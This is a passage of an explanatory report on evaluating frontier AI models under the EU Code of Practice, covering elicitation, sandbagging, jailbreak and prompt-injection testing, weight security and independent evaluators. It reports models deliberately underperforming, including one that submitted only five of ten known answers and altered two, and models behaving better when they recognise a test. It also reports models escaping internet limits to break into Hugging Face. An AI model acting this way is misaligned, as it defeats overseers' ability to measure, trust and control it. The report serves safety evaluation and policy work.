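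After that, the testers look for failures that were not caused by a lack of ability. A refusal, a crashed tool or a time limit that cuts off a long attack can each give a model a score of zero on a task it could have completed. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) treats elicitation experiments and debugging as distinct parts of an automated evaluation.

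The number of attempts can matter as much as the tools, because an attacker who loses nothing by failing will try more than once. Suppose the invented Model X has a 10% chance of completing any exercise on each attempt. With three independent attempts, it completes about 27% of the exercises, and with ten, about 65%. If it instead always completes the same six exercises and no others, extra attempts don't raise its score. A single run of the suite can't distinguish these cases, and the provider's tier definition doesn't specify how many attempts count.

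In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, compared what eight developers had disclosed about elicitation with the requirements of Appendix 3.2. It found something to report for three of them:

| Developer and model | What it disclosed |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More computation, scaffolding and tools in cyber tests; tools, versions without refusals and prompts revised after failures in tests on weapons |
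| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Twelve attempts at each cyber challenge, with tools; versions without refusals, scaffolding and prompting "where relevant", without saying in which tests |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Scaffolding, tools and 10 to 50 attempts in cyber tests; 50 attempts in tests of deceptive behaviour; prompt engineering for weapons and cyber risks |
| Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud | Nothing |

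The comparison covers only what the companies made public, and a company may do more than it discloses. Under the Code, the details belong in the Model Report, which goes to the AI Office. The duties had also applied for only three months. Still, any low scores the other five companies published have little value as public evidence, because the companies did not publicly describe the elicitation.

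### When the model recognises the test

The Code's definition of deception includes cases where a model detects that it is being evaluated and underperforms. Appendix 3.2 requires techniques that minimise the risk of deliberate underperformance, which researchers call "sandbagging".

The best models now recognise many tests. LessWrong contributor cheema (2026) discusses Anthropic's own figures for Claude Mythos 5.2 in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. Investigators used tools that read the model's internal activity during automated audits of its behaviour. In 43% of the transcripts, a judge found that the model treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a concrete choice, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, reports that Neo Research also found the ability to recognise tests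 in two leading Chinese models, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

Anthropic's figures don't show how much the model's awareness of being tested changed its behaviour, or in which direction, as cheema complains. Experiments that manipulate this awareness give a better idea. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* describes how OpenAI and the safety lab Apollo Research altered models' reasoning traces in 2025. Covert misbehaviour rose when they removed signs that the model suspected a test, and fell when they added such signs.

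In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) reports a smaller experiment that added one sentence to a task that tempts models to cheat. The sentence told the model that it was in a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor's fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and used a single environment, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

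All of these experiments concern how models behave, so they most weaken claims that a model does not tend to misbehave. There is less evidence that models spontaneously hide abilities. The Decoder describes a model that listed all ten correct answers in its reasoning, then submitted only five and changed two of them to wrong ones. In its 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic considers it possible that a model would underperform to improve its chances of release or to reduce the monitoring it faces, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*.

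Even a modest chance of sandbagging, where a model underperforms on purpose, weakens a low score as evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reader initially thinks Model X is equally likely to be above or below its tier. A model above the tier gets a low score by bad luck 5% of the time, and a model below it gets one 95% of the time. After a low score, the probability that the model is above the tier drops to 5%. If a model above the tier also has a 10% chance of sandbagging, the probability drops only to about 13%. If that chance is 50%, the probability drops only to about 36%, so the low score is rather weak evidence. A high score is much more robust because a model can't fake an intrusion that the testers can verify, although they should read the transcripts in case it cheated.

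Testers have several partial remedies for the problem. One is to search transcripts for signs of sandbagging. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic had a model check a random sample of 1,000 transcripts from its dangerous-capability tests for sandbagging or refusals. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, objects that this depends on the tested model revealing its intention in its visible reasoning, and expects that to stop working when it matters most. Another remedy is to make the tests more realistic. Anthropic has built scenarios from real internal transcripts, but admits that its measures of whether a model recognizes a test are imperfect.

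Further training looks more promising. The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models* describes a study in which one team trained an open model to give plausible but wrong answers, up to 90% of the time, when instructed to. Another team tried to recover the model's real ability using only weaker models as supervisors and ten verified answers. Reinforcement learning alone almost always failed, because the sandbagging model learned to fool its supervisor. The team recovered 88% to 99% of the model's full performance by first training it to imitate the supervisor's answers and then using reinforcement learning. The tasks were in mathematics, science and programming. The model had been trained to sandbag on command, and one that developed the habit by itself might be harder to correct.

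Interpretability tools examine a model's internal activity and can reveal test recognition that never appears in its output. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a tool that trains one copy of a model to describe the model's internal activity in text and another copy to reconstruct the activity from that text. The researchers used it on Claude Opus 4.6 before the model's release. According to The Decoder, the tool detected test recognition at rates above 5% in ten of 16 evaluations, while the model's stated recognition stayed near zero in most of them. But the training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not directly reward truthful descriptions, so the researchers had to check their findings with independent methods.

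On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team explained why it had shifted from its long-term aim of fully understanding neural networks to work that could help safety within about 18 months. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than its predecessor's. The Code includes reading reasoning traces as one way to show internal validity. These changes make that method less reliable and tools that look inside the model more important.

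These tools are most useful to a provider for finding problems. If they show that the model recognised a test, the provider knows to distrust a reassuring result. But the model may have recognised the test even if the tools show nothing, and they can't be used to work out what it would have scored if it had not recognised the test.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Human uplift studies measure how much a model helps the people using it, which tests of the model alone do not. The largest public one for laboratory biology is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), a randomised trial of 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. The trial randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and AI models, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind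 and OpenAI, with their safety classifiers switched off.

Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory. They worked on five tasks that together model building a virus from its genetic sequence. They received objectives but no protocols, and had to choose the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The main measure was completion of the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Hong and colleagues registered this measure in advance, and the staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

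Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant. More people with AI succeeded at growing cells, 68.8% against 55.3%, but this difference fell just short of significance (P = 0.059). Among participants who attended nearly all the sessions, the difference was significant, at 79.7% against 62.5%. People with AI also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. In a later analysis that pooled all the tasks, AI made success on a typical task an estimated 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

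The trial supports the conclusion that the models of mid-2025 did not enable a large share of novices to complete this work within eight weeks, but it does not establish that the models gave no help. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. The actual rates were so low that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, simplified some tasks and did not ask participants to combine the steps into one project.

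The trial provides even less evidence about later models. The newest models it included, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, became available to participants only in the last weeks, and developers have released several generations since. Users have changed too. The participants had four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of those with access to it never uploaded an image for analysis. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case. A provider releasing a model in late 2026 can copy the trial's design, but it can't use the result to show that its own model is safe.

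AI access had a larger effect in a study of computer-based tasks than in the laboratory. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), it raised novices' accuracy on biology tasks from about 5% to over 17%, an odds ratio of 4.16. The two studies also used different tasks, so the difference in results can't be attributed to the setting alone. Still, it suggests that providers can't assume a large effect on written tasks will carry over to physical work, or that a small effect in the laboratory will stay small. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, describes uplift studies as harder tests that match real risks more closely, at a time when models are approaching the maximum score on many benchmarks.

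These studies also have weaknesses. The experts Paskov and colleagues interviewed said that models can change during a study, as they did in this trial, and that it is hard to keep comparison groups from using AI. Hong and colleagues blocked AI tools on the devices and the network, but four of the 76 people in the comparison group still reported using them occasionally. Removing those four did not change the conclusions. The experts' proposed remedies included fixed model versions and agreed conventions for comparison groups.

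### Staff, access and time

Appendix 3.4 requires evaluation teams to combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk, so a cyber team needs people who understand real attacks as well as people who understand models. The Code gives three indications of a suitable background:

- a PhD, recognised peer-reviewed publications or equivalent experience
- having developed a published evaluation method for the risk that is peer-reviewed or in wide use
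- three years' work in a directly relevant field, or equivalent experience if the field is new

The team must have adequate access to the model, including the version with the fewest safety mitigations. Without that version, the team can't tell what the model is unable to do from what it refuses to do. Where appropriate, the team also gets the model's internal activations, raw outputs and reasoning traces, which tools like Anthropic's need. It should receive relevant information such as the system prompt, training data and earlier test results. Wider access makes theft or leakage more likely, so the provider must secure the tests accordingly. The same rules on access, information and time apply to the independent external evaluators whom a signatory must usually bring in.

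The Code gives at least 20 business days as an example of an appropriate time for evaluating most risks with most methods. This includes designing or adapting the tests, debugging them, running them and analysing the results. It is not a fixed minimum, and for some methods it is far too short. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, the laboratory sessions alone took 39 days. A provider that wants such a study before a launch will probably have to run it on an earlier version of the model, then show that the result still holds for the version it releases.

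The compute budget must allow for long runs, parallel runs and repeats, and the signatory must supply enough staff and engineering support to find the bugs and refusals that artificially lower scores. For the invented Model X, going from one attempt at each of 60 exercises to ten attempts at each of 240 means 2,400 runs instead of 60, or 40 times the computation if the runs are equally long. The Code does not specify how much is adequate, but the signatory must describe its team's access and resources in the Model Report so the AI Office can see whether a low score with a narrow interval came from a serious attempt with enough resources.

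## Showing that safety and security mitigations work

The hypothetical Model X scored below its tier, but not by enough to show that it can't carry out an intrusion. Its provider therefore also claims that, even if Model X can do so, refusal training, filters and bans on abusive accounts stop criminal groups from using it for one.

Measure 5.1 requires safety mitigations to be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", for example when users try to bypass them (jailbreaking) or retrain the model. They must also suit the way the provider releases and distributes the model. The Code does not define sufficient robustness, but Appendix 3.3 ties the breadth and depth of testing to how much the provider's decision depends on specific mitigations. A provider can test its filters lightly if the model is too weak to cause the harm, but not if the filters are the only thing preventing an attacker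 from causing it with a capable model.

The testing techniques must be at least state of the art. They must take into account how far the mitigations work as planned, how far anyone has circumvented, disabled or subverted them, and how likely their effectiveness is to change. In the Model Report, the provider describes every safety mitigation, explains how it meets Measure 5.1 and states its limitations.

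### Risk with and without the mitigations

The required comparison between the risk with mitigations in place and the risk from the fully elicited model is a good guide to how thorough the testing must be.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) shows one way to argue that safeguards reduce risk. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The paper's hypothetical developer first estimates the risk without its model and the risk if it released the model with no safeguards. A red team then tries to get the safeguarded model to answer a representative set of harmful requests, and the developer records how long each success takes. The developer adds that time to its estimate of how long a real attack would take. Fewer attackers will put in the longer time, so the estimated risk falls.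 The method builds on principles for evaluating safeguards from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models.

In the invented risk model, criminal groups cause €2 million of damage a year without Model X and €16 million with it. If the mitigations prevent nine in ten groups from getting any use out of Model X, only a tenth of the €14 million increase remains, and the damage comes to €3.4 million a year. The provider's case depends on this €12.6 million reduction, so the "nine in ten" figure needs more testing than almost any other number in the estimate.

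This number is also the hardest to get. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) acknowledges that red-teaming can measure how difficult it is to reach a dangerous capability, but that relating this difficulty to overall risk needs more research. Clymer and colleagues relate the two partly through expert judgement about how much time attackers would be willing to spend.

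### Forty failed attempts

The provider of the invented Model X has its testers make 40 independent attempts to bypass the mitigations, and all 40 fail. If each attempt has the same chance *p* of success, the chance of seeing *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance drops to 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For 40 failed attempts, the upper bound on the success rate is about 7.2%. At that rate, an attacker who makes ten attempts succeeds at least once with a probability of 1 − (1 − 0.072)¹⁰, or about 53%. The true rate may be far lower, even zero, but 40 failures don't rule out a model that an attacker would bypass more often than not in ten attempts. To lower the ten-attempt figure to 5%, the provider would need about 585 failures and no successes.

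The calculation favors the provider because it assumes that the 40 attempts were independent, but testers often try variations on a single idea. If the 40 attempts provide only as much information as ten independent ones, the bound rises to about 26%.

Attackers' attempts aren't independent either, which works in the provider's favour. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) gives figures for prompt injection, a related attack in which someone hides instructions in material that a model reads. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, a single attempt succeeded 3.1% of the time, and at least one of 15 attempts succeeded 20.0% of the time. If the attempts had been independent, the second figure would have been about 38%. Persistence still raised the success rate more than sixfold.

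Who made the attempts matters at least as much as how many there were. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) describes tests of several generations of filters against requests for help with weapons. For one version, participants in a paid bounty programme submitted about 569,000 queries without finding a bypass that got detailed answers to all the target questions. Expert red-teamers outside the programme found such bypasses, but needed automated tools and a great deal of effort. Testers made about 198,000 attempts on a later version over an estimated 1,736 hours and found one serious weakness, which took 30 hours to discover.

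Whether testers find a bypass depends on how hard they search as well as on the model, and a yes-or-no result can hide improvements in a model's safeguards. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says the institute has found weaknesses in every system it has tested, but that for certain kinds of request, experts needed 40 times as much effort to bypass one model as to bypass another released six months earlier. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes this as a rise from minutes to several hours.

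A better claim for the invented Model X would be: "Four experienced testers, with any tools a small criminal group could obtain, spent 400 hours and found no method that worked on more than half of our 50 intrusion requests." A reader can compare that effort with what a real group would put in. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* recommends using testers who did not build the mitigations, because the builders may overlook the same weaknesses again. It also recommends giving the testers extra advantages, because a real attacker may work much harder than they do.

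### Why the layers do not multiply

Model X has several layers of protection. Its provider can multiply their failure rates to estimate the share of attempts that get past all of them only if the layers fail independently. For example, if refusal training, an input filter and an output filter each miss 10% of attempts and fail independently, 0.1% of attempts get past all three.

Multiplying the layers' miss rates works only if the layers fail independently, and a skilled attempt is likely to be harder for all of them to catch. Suppose one attempt in ten is skilled, and each of three layers misses 60% of skilled attempts and about 4.4% of the others. Each layer still misses 10% of attempts on average, so multiplying the rates gives 0.1%. But a skilled attempt gets past all three layers with a probability of 0.6³, or about 22%, so about 2.2% of all attempts get through, which is about 22 times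 the multiplied figure. This calculation still assumes that the layers fail independently among attempts of the same skill level. An attacker who can see which attempts fail will also look for weaknesses the layers share.

Cunningham and colleagues found that the judgements of two separate filter models correlated more closely with each other than a filter's judgements did with those of a probe, a simple detector that reads the protected model's internal activity. Combining the filter with the probe also reduced successful attacks more than combining the two filters. The provider of Model X should test all its safeguards together, and adding a different kind of safeguard would probably help more than adding another filter.

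Testing all mitigations at once isn't always practical, because testers who keep losing their accounts find fewer weaknesses. Clymer and colleagues have their developer suspend bans during the main test and tell testers when they would have been banned. A separate team measures how long it takes to get around a ban. The developer adds that time to the main result, so it can estimate the total time an attacker needs without multiplying probabilities.

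Even a sound result can become outdated. The AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #76* reports that the US government restricted access to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, days after its release, because of a bypass of its cyber safeguards. To catch such failures, the developer described by Clymer and colleagues keeps testing after release and forecasts its risk a month ahead, which is how long it expects to need for a fix. If the forecast risk approaches the limit, the developer repairs the safeguards or restricts access.

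### A test of four models

In July 2026, the non-profit FAR.AI compared the safeguards of four leading models under the same conditions. The team collected 67 techniques, mostly from public sources, and combined them into 1,500 attacks (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, *AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). Software assembled 1,000 of these largely at random, and an experienced red-teamer designed the other 500.

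The team tested the attacks using 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. It tried every attack on a few requests in each area and ran only the promising ones on all 72. It counted an attack as "universal" if it worked on at least three quarters of the requests in an area.

| Model | Universal attacks among 1,000 random ones | Universal attacks among 500 by an expert | Average cost of finding one by random search |
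|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |

The costs assume an attacker who has FAR.AI's tools, so they are more useful for comparing models than for estimating what a real attacker would pay. The overall figures also don't show how results differ between risks. Random search found no universal attack in biology against any of the four models, so providers of even the two weaker ones might be able to support a claim about biological misuse, though not the same claim about cyber offence. Providers also cannot assume that mitigations carry over from one version to the next. Grok 4.5 resisted the expert's biological attacks, ten of which had worked on Grok 4.3, but it was at least as vulnerable as Grok 4.3 in the other four areas.

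*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's summary of the test, calls the two clean results "not a certificate of safety". Zero successes in 1,000 random attacks on Model X are consistent with a true success rate of up to about 0.3%. The 67 techniques allow more than 100 million combinations, so some 300,000 universal attacks could still exist. FAR.AI also left out methods that repeatedly adapt an attack to a model's responses, which are often more powerful.

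Grading is another source of error. The team checked its automatic grader against human labels on 600 responses and found that the grader missed 23.6% of the successful bypasses, and a third of those in biology. If the provider of the invented Model X used a grader with the same overall miss rate, the upper bound would rise from 7.2% to about 9.4%.

Timm and colleagues did not check whether the answers they obtained were accurate, and a bypass can make a model less competent. Cunningham and colleagues found that two bypass methods cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and 49% with the other. Timm and colleagues cite newer research in which this loss disappears as models become more capable, which weakens the case for counting it as a mitigation.

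The test also bears on what "appropriate" means in Measure 5.1. FAR.AI built its minimum standard from defences that other leading developers already use in their products. xAI and Google, which developed the two weaker models, are both signatories. A signatory will find it hard to argue that its mitigations are robust enough if its model fails against attacks that competitors' models withstand, whatever its own tests found.

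### When users can remove the mitigations

All of this assumes that the provider runs the model on its own computers. If it publishes the model's parameters (the "weights"), anyone can download the model and change it. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) explains that users can then switch off the filters, train away the refusals or add harmful capabilities, and the provider can't monitor them, ban them or recall the model.

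Most of the mitigations in Model X's case would disappear on the day of release. The effect of removing dangerous material from the training data would last longer, since users can't simply switch it off, but they may be able to train the missing knowledge back in. As with Meta's tests of Llama 3, results for the original download would therefore provide little evidence about the risk. The provider in effect has to return to the claim that the model can't do what the scenario requires, and show that this is still true after its testers have retrained the model as attackers would.

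That claim is getting harder to support. Zhang cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only six months to a year. When OpenAI studied the tamper resistance of its open-weight gpt-oss-120b in 2025, the model scored 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model on a test of practical biological knowledge.

A provider that publishes weights also has to decide in advance which attackers to plan for, because it can't tighten access later. Zhang proposes specifying six things before testing begins: the attackers' technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. If the scenario for Model X includes a group that can rent computing power for retraining, a test in which the attackers only write prompts is too weak. The provider could also hold back the weights at first, which the Code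 gives as an example of a mitigation. This gives the provider time to learn from real use, but the protection ends once it publishes the weights.

### Protecting the model from theft

Someone who steals the parameters of a closed model is in much the same position as someone who downloads an open one. Every claim about Model X's filters and bans therefore depends on the further claim that nobody will steal the model. Commitment 6 covers theft, unauthorised access and unauthorised release, and applies until the provider publishes the parameters or securely deletes them.

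Measure 6.1 requires a Security Goal, which states whom the security measures are meant to stop. The goal must cover at least outside attackers who do not work for a state, and insiders. Samwald and colleagues define the outside attacker unusually precisely, as roughly equivalent to:

- ten experienced cybersecurity professionals
- who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation
- and have major attack infrastructure already, but no access to the company

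Insiders include disgruntled employees, industrial spies, and AI models that try to copy themselves to outside systems. The minimum does not mention foreign intelligence services, but the provider must add any other attackers it expects, given its models' current and future capabilities. The developer of a model that can find weaknesses in critical infrastructure would almost certainly need to include states.

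Appendix 4 then lists objectives, each with specific measures for achieving it:

| Area | Objectives | Examples of listed measures |
|---|---|---|
| General security | Keep intruders and malware out of the network | Multi-factor authentication, email filtering, regular updates |
| Stored parameters | Account for every copy and prevent unauthorised copying | A register of all copies, encryption, restricted physical access |
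| Access through software | Limit who and what can reach the parameters in use | Explicit permission, which the provider checks at least every six months; code reviews; limits on output |
| Insiders | Prevent theft and sabotage by staff or models | Background checks, isolated environments for models, checks for tampering with training data |
| Assurance | Confirm that the measures work and detect attacks | Outside reviews, red-teaming, bug bounties, monitoring, a response team |

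The provider can phase these measures in as the model becomes more capable. It can also replace a listed measure if the substitute achieves the same objective, but must justify the substitute in the Model Report. For example, if local employment law limits background checks, the provider of Model X might require two people to approve any access to the parameters. It would then have to explain how this stops a spy who joins the company, and what happens if two employees collude.

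The Code requires independent validation of security only if the provider's internal expertise is inadequate, and the provider is the first to judge whether it is. The Model Report must include any available report from an outside review, subject to confidentiality. The AI Office should compare the effort behind any security test with the Security Goal. Ten professionals working for four months put in more than 170 person-weeks, while two people testing for two weeks put in four person-weeks. A clean result from the smaller effort would show little about whether the provider can withstand the attacker in the Code.

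### Models not worth stealing

A model is exempt from Commitment 6 if its capabilities are "inferior" to those of at least one model whose parameters anyone can download. The reason is that a thief gains little from stealing a model when a better one is free. The exemption covers only security, so the provider must still have appropriate safety mitigations.

The Code does not explain how to compare two models that are good at different things. If Model X were worse than an open-weight model at most tasks but better at breaking into networks, a criminal group would still have a reason to steal it. The purpose of the exemption suggests that a provider should show that its model is inferior with respect to every systemic risk it has identified. The glossary treats "model" as a single version in such comparisons. The sensible choice is the most capable version the provider stores, with the fewest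 safety mitigations, because a thief would want that one.

Developers of the most advanced models probably can't use the exemption currently. In 2026 the AI Security Institute and its US counterpart found that Kimi K3, an open-weight model, trailed the leading closed US models on cyber capability. But if open-weight models are only six months to a year behind, a closed model may qualify within a year of its release. Its provider could then stop guarding the model, which it previously had to protect from ten professionals with a million euros.

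## Having independent evaluators test the claims

So far the provider, which wants to release the model, has written and run the exercises and attacked its own filters. Appendix 3.5 of the Code therefore requires independent external evaluators to test the model in addition to the provider's own team. The same rules on rigour and elicitation apply to their work.

### When a provider needs outside evaluators

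The duty to have independent evaluators is part of the full assessment and applies to each systemic risk separately. A biosecurity group that tests whether a model helps with weapons has not tested any claim about cyber offence, so the provider of a new frontier model may need several evaluators to cover the four specified risks.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice allows a provider to go without an outside evaluator for a risk in two cases. The first is when its model counts as similarly safe or safer than a reference model with regard to that risk. The second is when the provider has looked for qualified evaluators and failed to appoint any. The search must begin early, for instance with a public call that stays open for 20 business days, and the provider must promptly notify the evaluators it identifies.

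A provider that cannot find an independent evaluator must account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The Code does not quantify this uncertainty. At the least, the provider should be less reassured by an internal score just below a risk tier than by the same score with outside confirmation.

A call for evaluators lasting 20 business days, followed by 20 business days of testing, takes eight weeks. The provider also has to vet the evaluators, agree contracts and set up secure access. A company that wants to release a model within a month of finishing it will have to open the call while the model is still in training.

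Read literally, the exception for a failed search does not depend on why the search failed. A provider could offer so little access, or such restrictive terms, that every good evaluator declined. The AI Office could detect this only by looking at the terms as well as the announcement. A provider that relies on the exception should therefore keep a record of who applied, what it offered them and why each negotiation failed. It already has to justify using either exception in the Model Report.

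### Who counts as independent and qualified

To be independent under the Code, an evaluator must have no financial, operational or management dependence on the provider or the provider's subsidiaries or associates. It must also be free from the provider's control when it reaches conclusions or makes recommendations, and contractual safeguards and conflict-of-interest policies must protect that freedom.

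A testing firm that the provider owns is clearly not independent. An evaluator that accepts a fee from the provider is harder to judge, because the Code does not specify when a fee makes an evaluator dependent. An evaluator with a €5 million budget can afford to lose a client that pays €100,000, but probably not one that pays €3 million.

The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, sets a more specific test: leading AI companies should not own or govern the evaluator or have other significant business with it, and no payment may depend on its findings. The evaluator could still charge an ordinary fee, though the letter also calls for funding that would continue after an unfavorable report. The forum is an industry group for evaluators, some of whom would presumably be hired for these evaluations.

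To be adequately qualified, an evaluator needs:

- significant expertise in the risk, and skill and experience in evaluating models
- appropriate protocols for keeping information secure
- an agreement to protect commercially confidential information, if it needs access to any

To qualify, an evaluator may have to accept a broad clause in the confidentiality agreement, and it may then be unable to publish its best evidence. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* quotes a person familiar with past dealings who said that information AI companies regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with the information needed to judge a model's risk.

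The provider must give outside evaluators the same standard of access and resources as its own team. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that access to a model's internal activity is especially important for evaluating the risk of loss of control. Tests that use only a model's inputs and outputs have been a useful first check, but a deceptive model may behave well in them.

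Some of the conditions protect the provider. Evaluators who could access unreleased parameters may have to pass background checks, and the provider may rely on an evaluator's own assurance that it has enough staff. The provider may not store or analyse the evaluators' inputs or the model's answers without the evaluators' express permission. This protects the test, because the provider might otherwise train its next model on the questions, which would make a good score much weaker evidence.

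The Model Report must describe the access that the evaluators had, unless the evaluators give this information directly to the AI Office. Direct reporting seems preferable when the evaluators and the provider disagree about whether the access was adequate.

### How the AI Office wants to score evaluators

A provider chooses its own evaluators, so it is also the first to judge whether they are qualified and independent. The AI Office is developing a scoring system that would leave less to the provider's discretion. The Office presented a proposal at an online workshop on 15 July 2026 and published a report on the discussion on 21 October.

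According to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, the system would score evaluators on their qualifications and independence. Qualifications include knowledge of the risk and skill in evaluating models. Independence means freedom from the provider's managerial, financial or operational influence.

Experts from 19 organisations took part in the July workshop. In its *Call for participants* (2026), the European Commission had asked for people with experience of evaluating such models or a strong record in AI governance. Some of those who commented on the scoring system would therefore probably be scored under it.

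The feedback was positive overall, but participants raised questions and concerns, suggested clarifications to the scoring system, and commented on the criteria for financial and management independence. The AI Office responded at the workshop and in the report, which it describes as its current view and subject to change. Providers can use the criteria as a guide to what the AI Office will look for, but a good score does not guarantee that the Office will accept an evaluator's work.

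Funding complicates evaluators' independence. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) describes a handful of small groups, mostly non-profits, with no agreement on who should fund them. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) adds that evaluators have much less power than the companies they assess. Scoring financial independence strictly would shrink an already small pool, while scoring it leniently would admit evaluators too dependent on a client's money to risk offending it.

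The AI Office also has to decide whether strength in one area can make up for weakness in another. If it added the scores together, the provider's own highly qualified team could pass. Separate minimum scores would better fit the Code, which requires evaluators to be both qualified and independent.

### Free access after release

Once a model is on the market, Measure 3.5 separately requires the provider, as part of its monitoring, to give an "adequate number" of independent evaluators adequate free access to the model. The Code does not specify how many evaluators are enough.

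| | Before release (Appendix 3.5) | After release (Measure 3.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Finding evaluators | The provider searches for them, for instance through a public call | Evaluators apply, and the provider assesses them by criteria it has published |
| Access | The same standard as for the provider's own team | The most capable released version, the matching version with the fewest mitigations, and their reasoning traces if available |
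| Provider's use of test data | May not store or analyse inputs and outputs without permission | May use results only to assess and reduce systemic risk; may not train on test data without permission |
| Retaliation and delay | No specific rule | No retaliation against evaluators who meet five conditions; a limit on delaying publication |
| Exceptions | The model is similarly safe or safer, or the search failed | The model is similarly safe or safer |

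The provider can grant access over the internet, on its premises, on hardware it supplies or by publishing the model's parameters. It may give fewer people access to the version without safeguards than to the ordinary one, and apply stricter criteria and security measures. That is reasonable, because a leak of that version could cause the harm the evaluators are testing for.

The ban on retaliation covers legal action and technical measures, such as closing an evaluator's account. This matters because an evaluator who tries to get dangerous answers out of a model looks much like an attacker. The protection applies as long as evaluators:

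- do not deliberately disrupt the model's availability without permission
- do not deliberately access, change or use sensitive user data unlawfully, and limit, keep private and delete any they come across
- do not deliberately use their access for anything that poses a significant risk to public safety and security
- do not use their findings to threaten anyone
- follow the provider's public procedure for disclosing vulnerabilities

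Under that procedure, the provider may not delay or block publication of the findings for more than 30 business days after learning of them. It may take longer only if this is exceptionally necessary, for instance because publication would materially increase the risk. If an evaluator finds a serious weakness 20 business days after release and the provider uses the full period, the public learns of it about ten weeks after the launch. The exception makes sense for a bypass that anyone could copy, but the Code does not name anyone to settle disputes over whether it applies.

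The ban also does not cover employees who talk to evaluators. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called breaches of its rules on sensitive company information. According to CNBC, two of them believe they were dismissed because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Elsewhere, the Code describes protection for staff who report risks to the authorities as a sign of a healthy company culture, but evaluators are not authorities. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, evaluators who depend on candid conversations with staff will learn less if staff are afraid to speak.

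### Evaluators inside the company

Most outside evaluators have tested nearly finished models through an external interface. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this testing comes too late and covers too little. Some severe risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, and many depend on the company's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model. A model may also recognise a test and behave differently.

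Apollo's main example is an incident in July 2026 that a test just before release could not have prevented. During internal testing, OpenAI models got around limits on their internet access and then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

The alternative is embedded evaluation, which the AI Office defines as giving qualified independent evaluators employee-like access to a provider's internal models, systems, staff and documentation over an extended period. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) dates the first such assessment to March 2026. An employee of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. That summer, staff from METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, spent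 six days on site at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident, but could not query the model involved.

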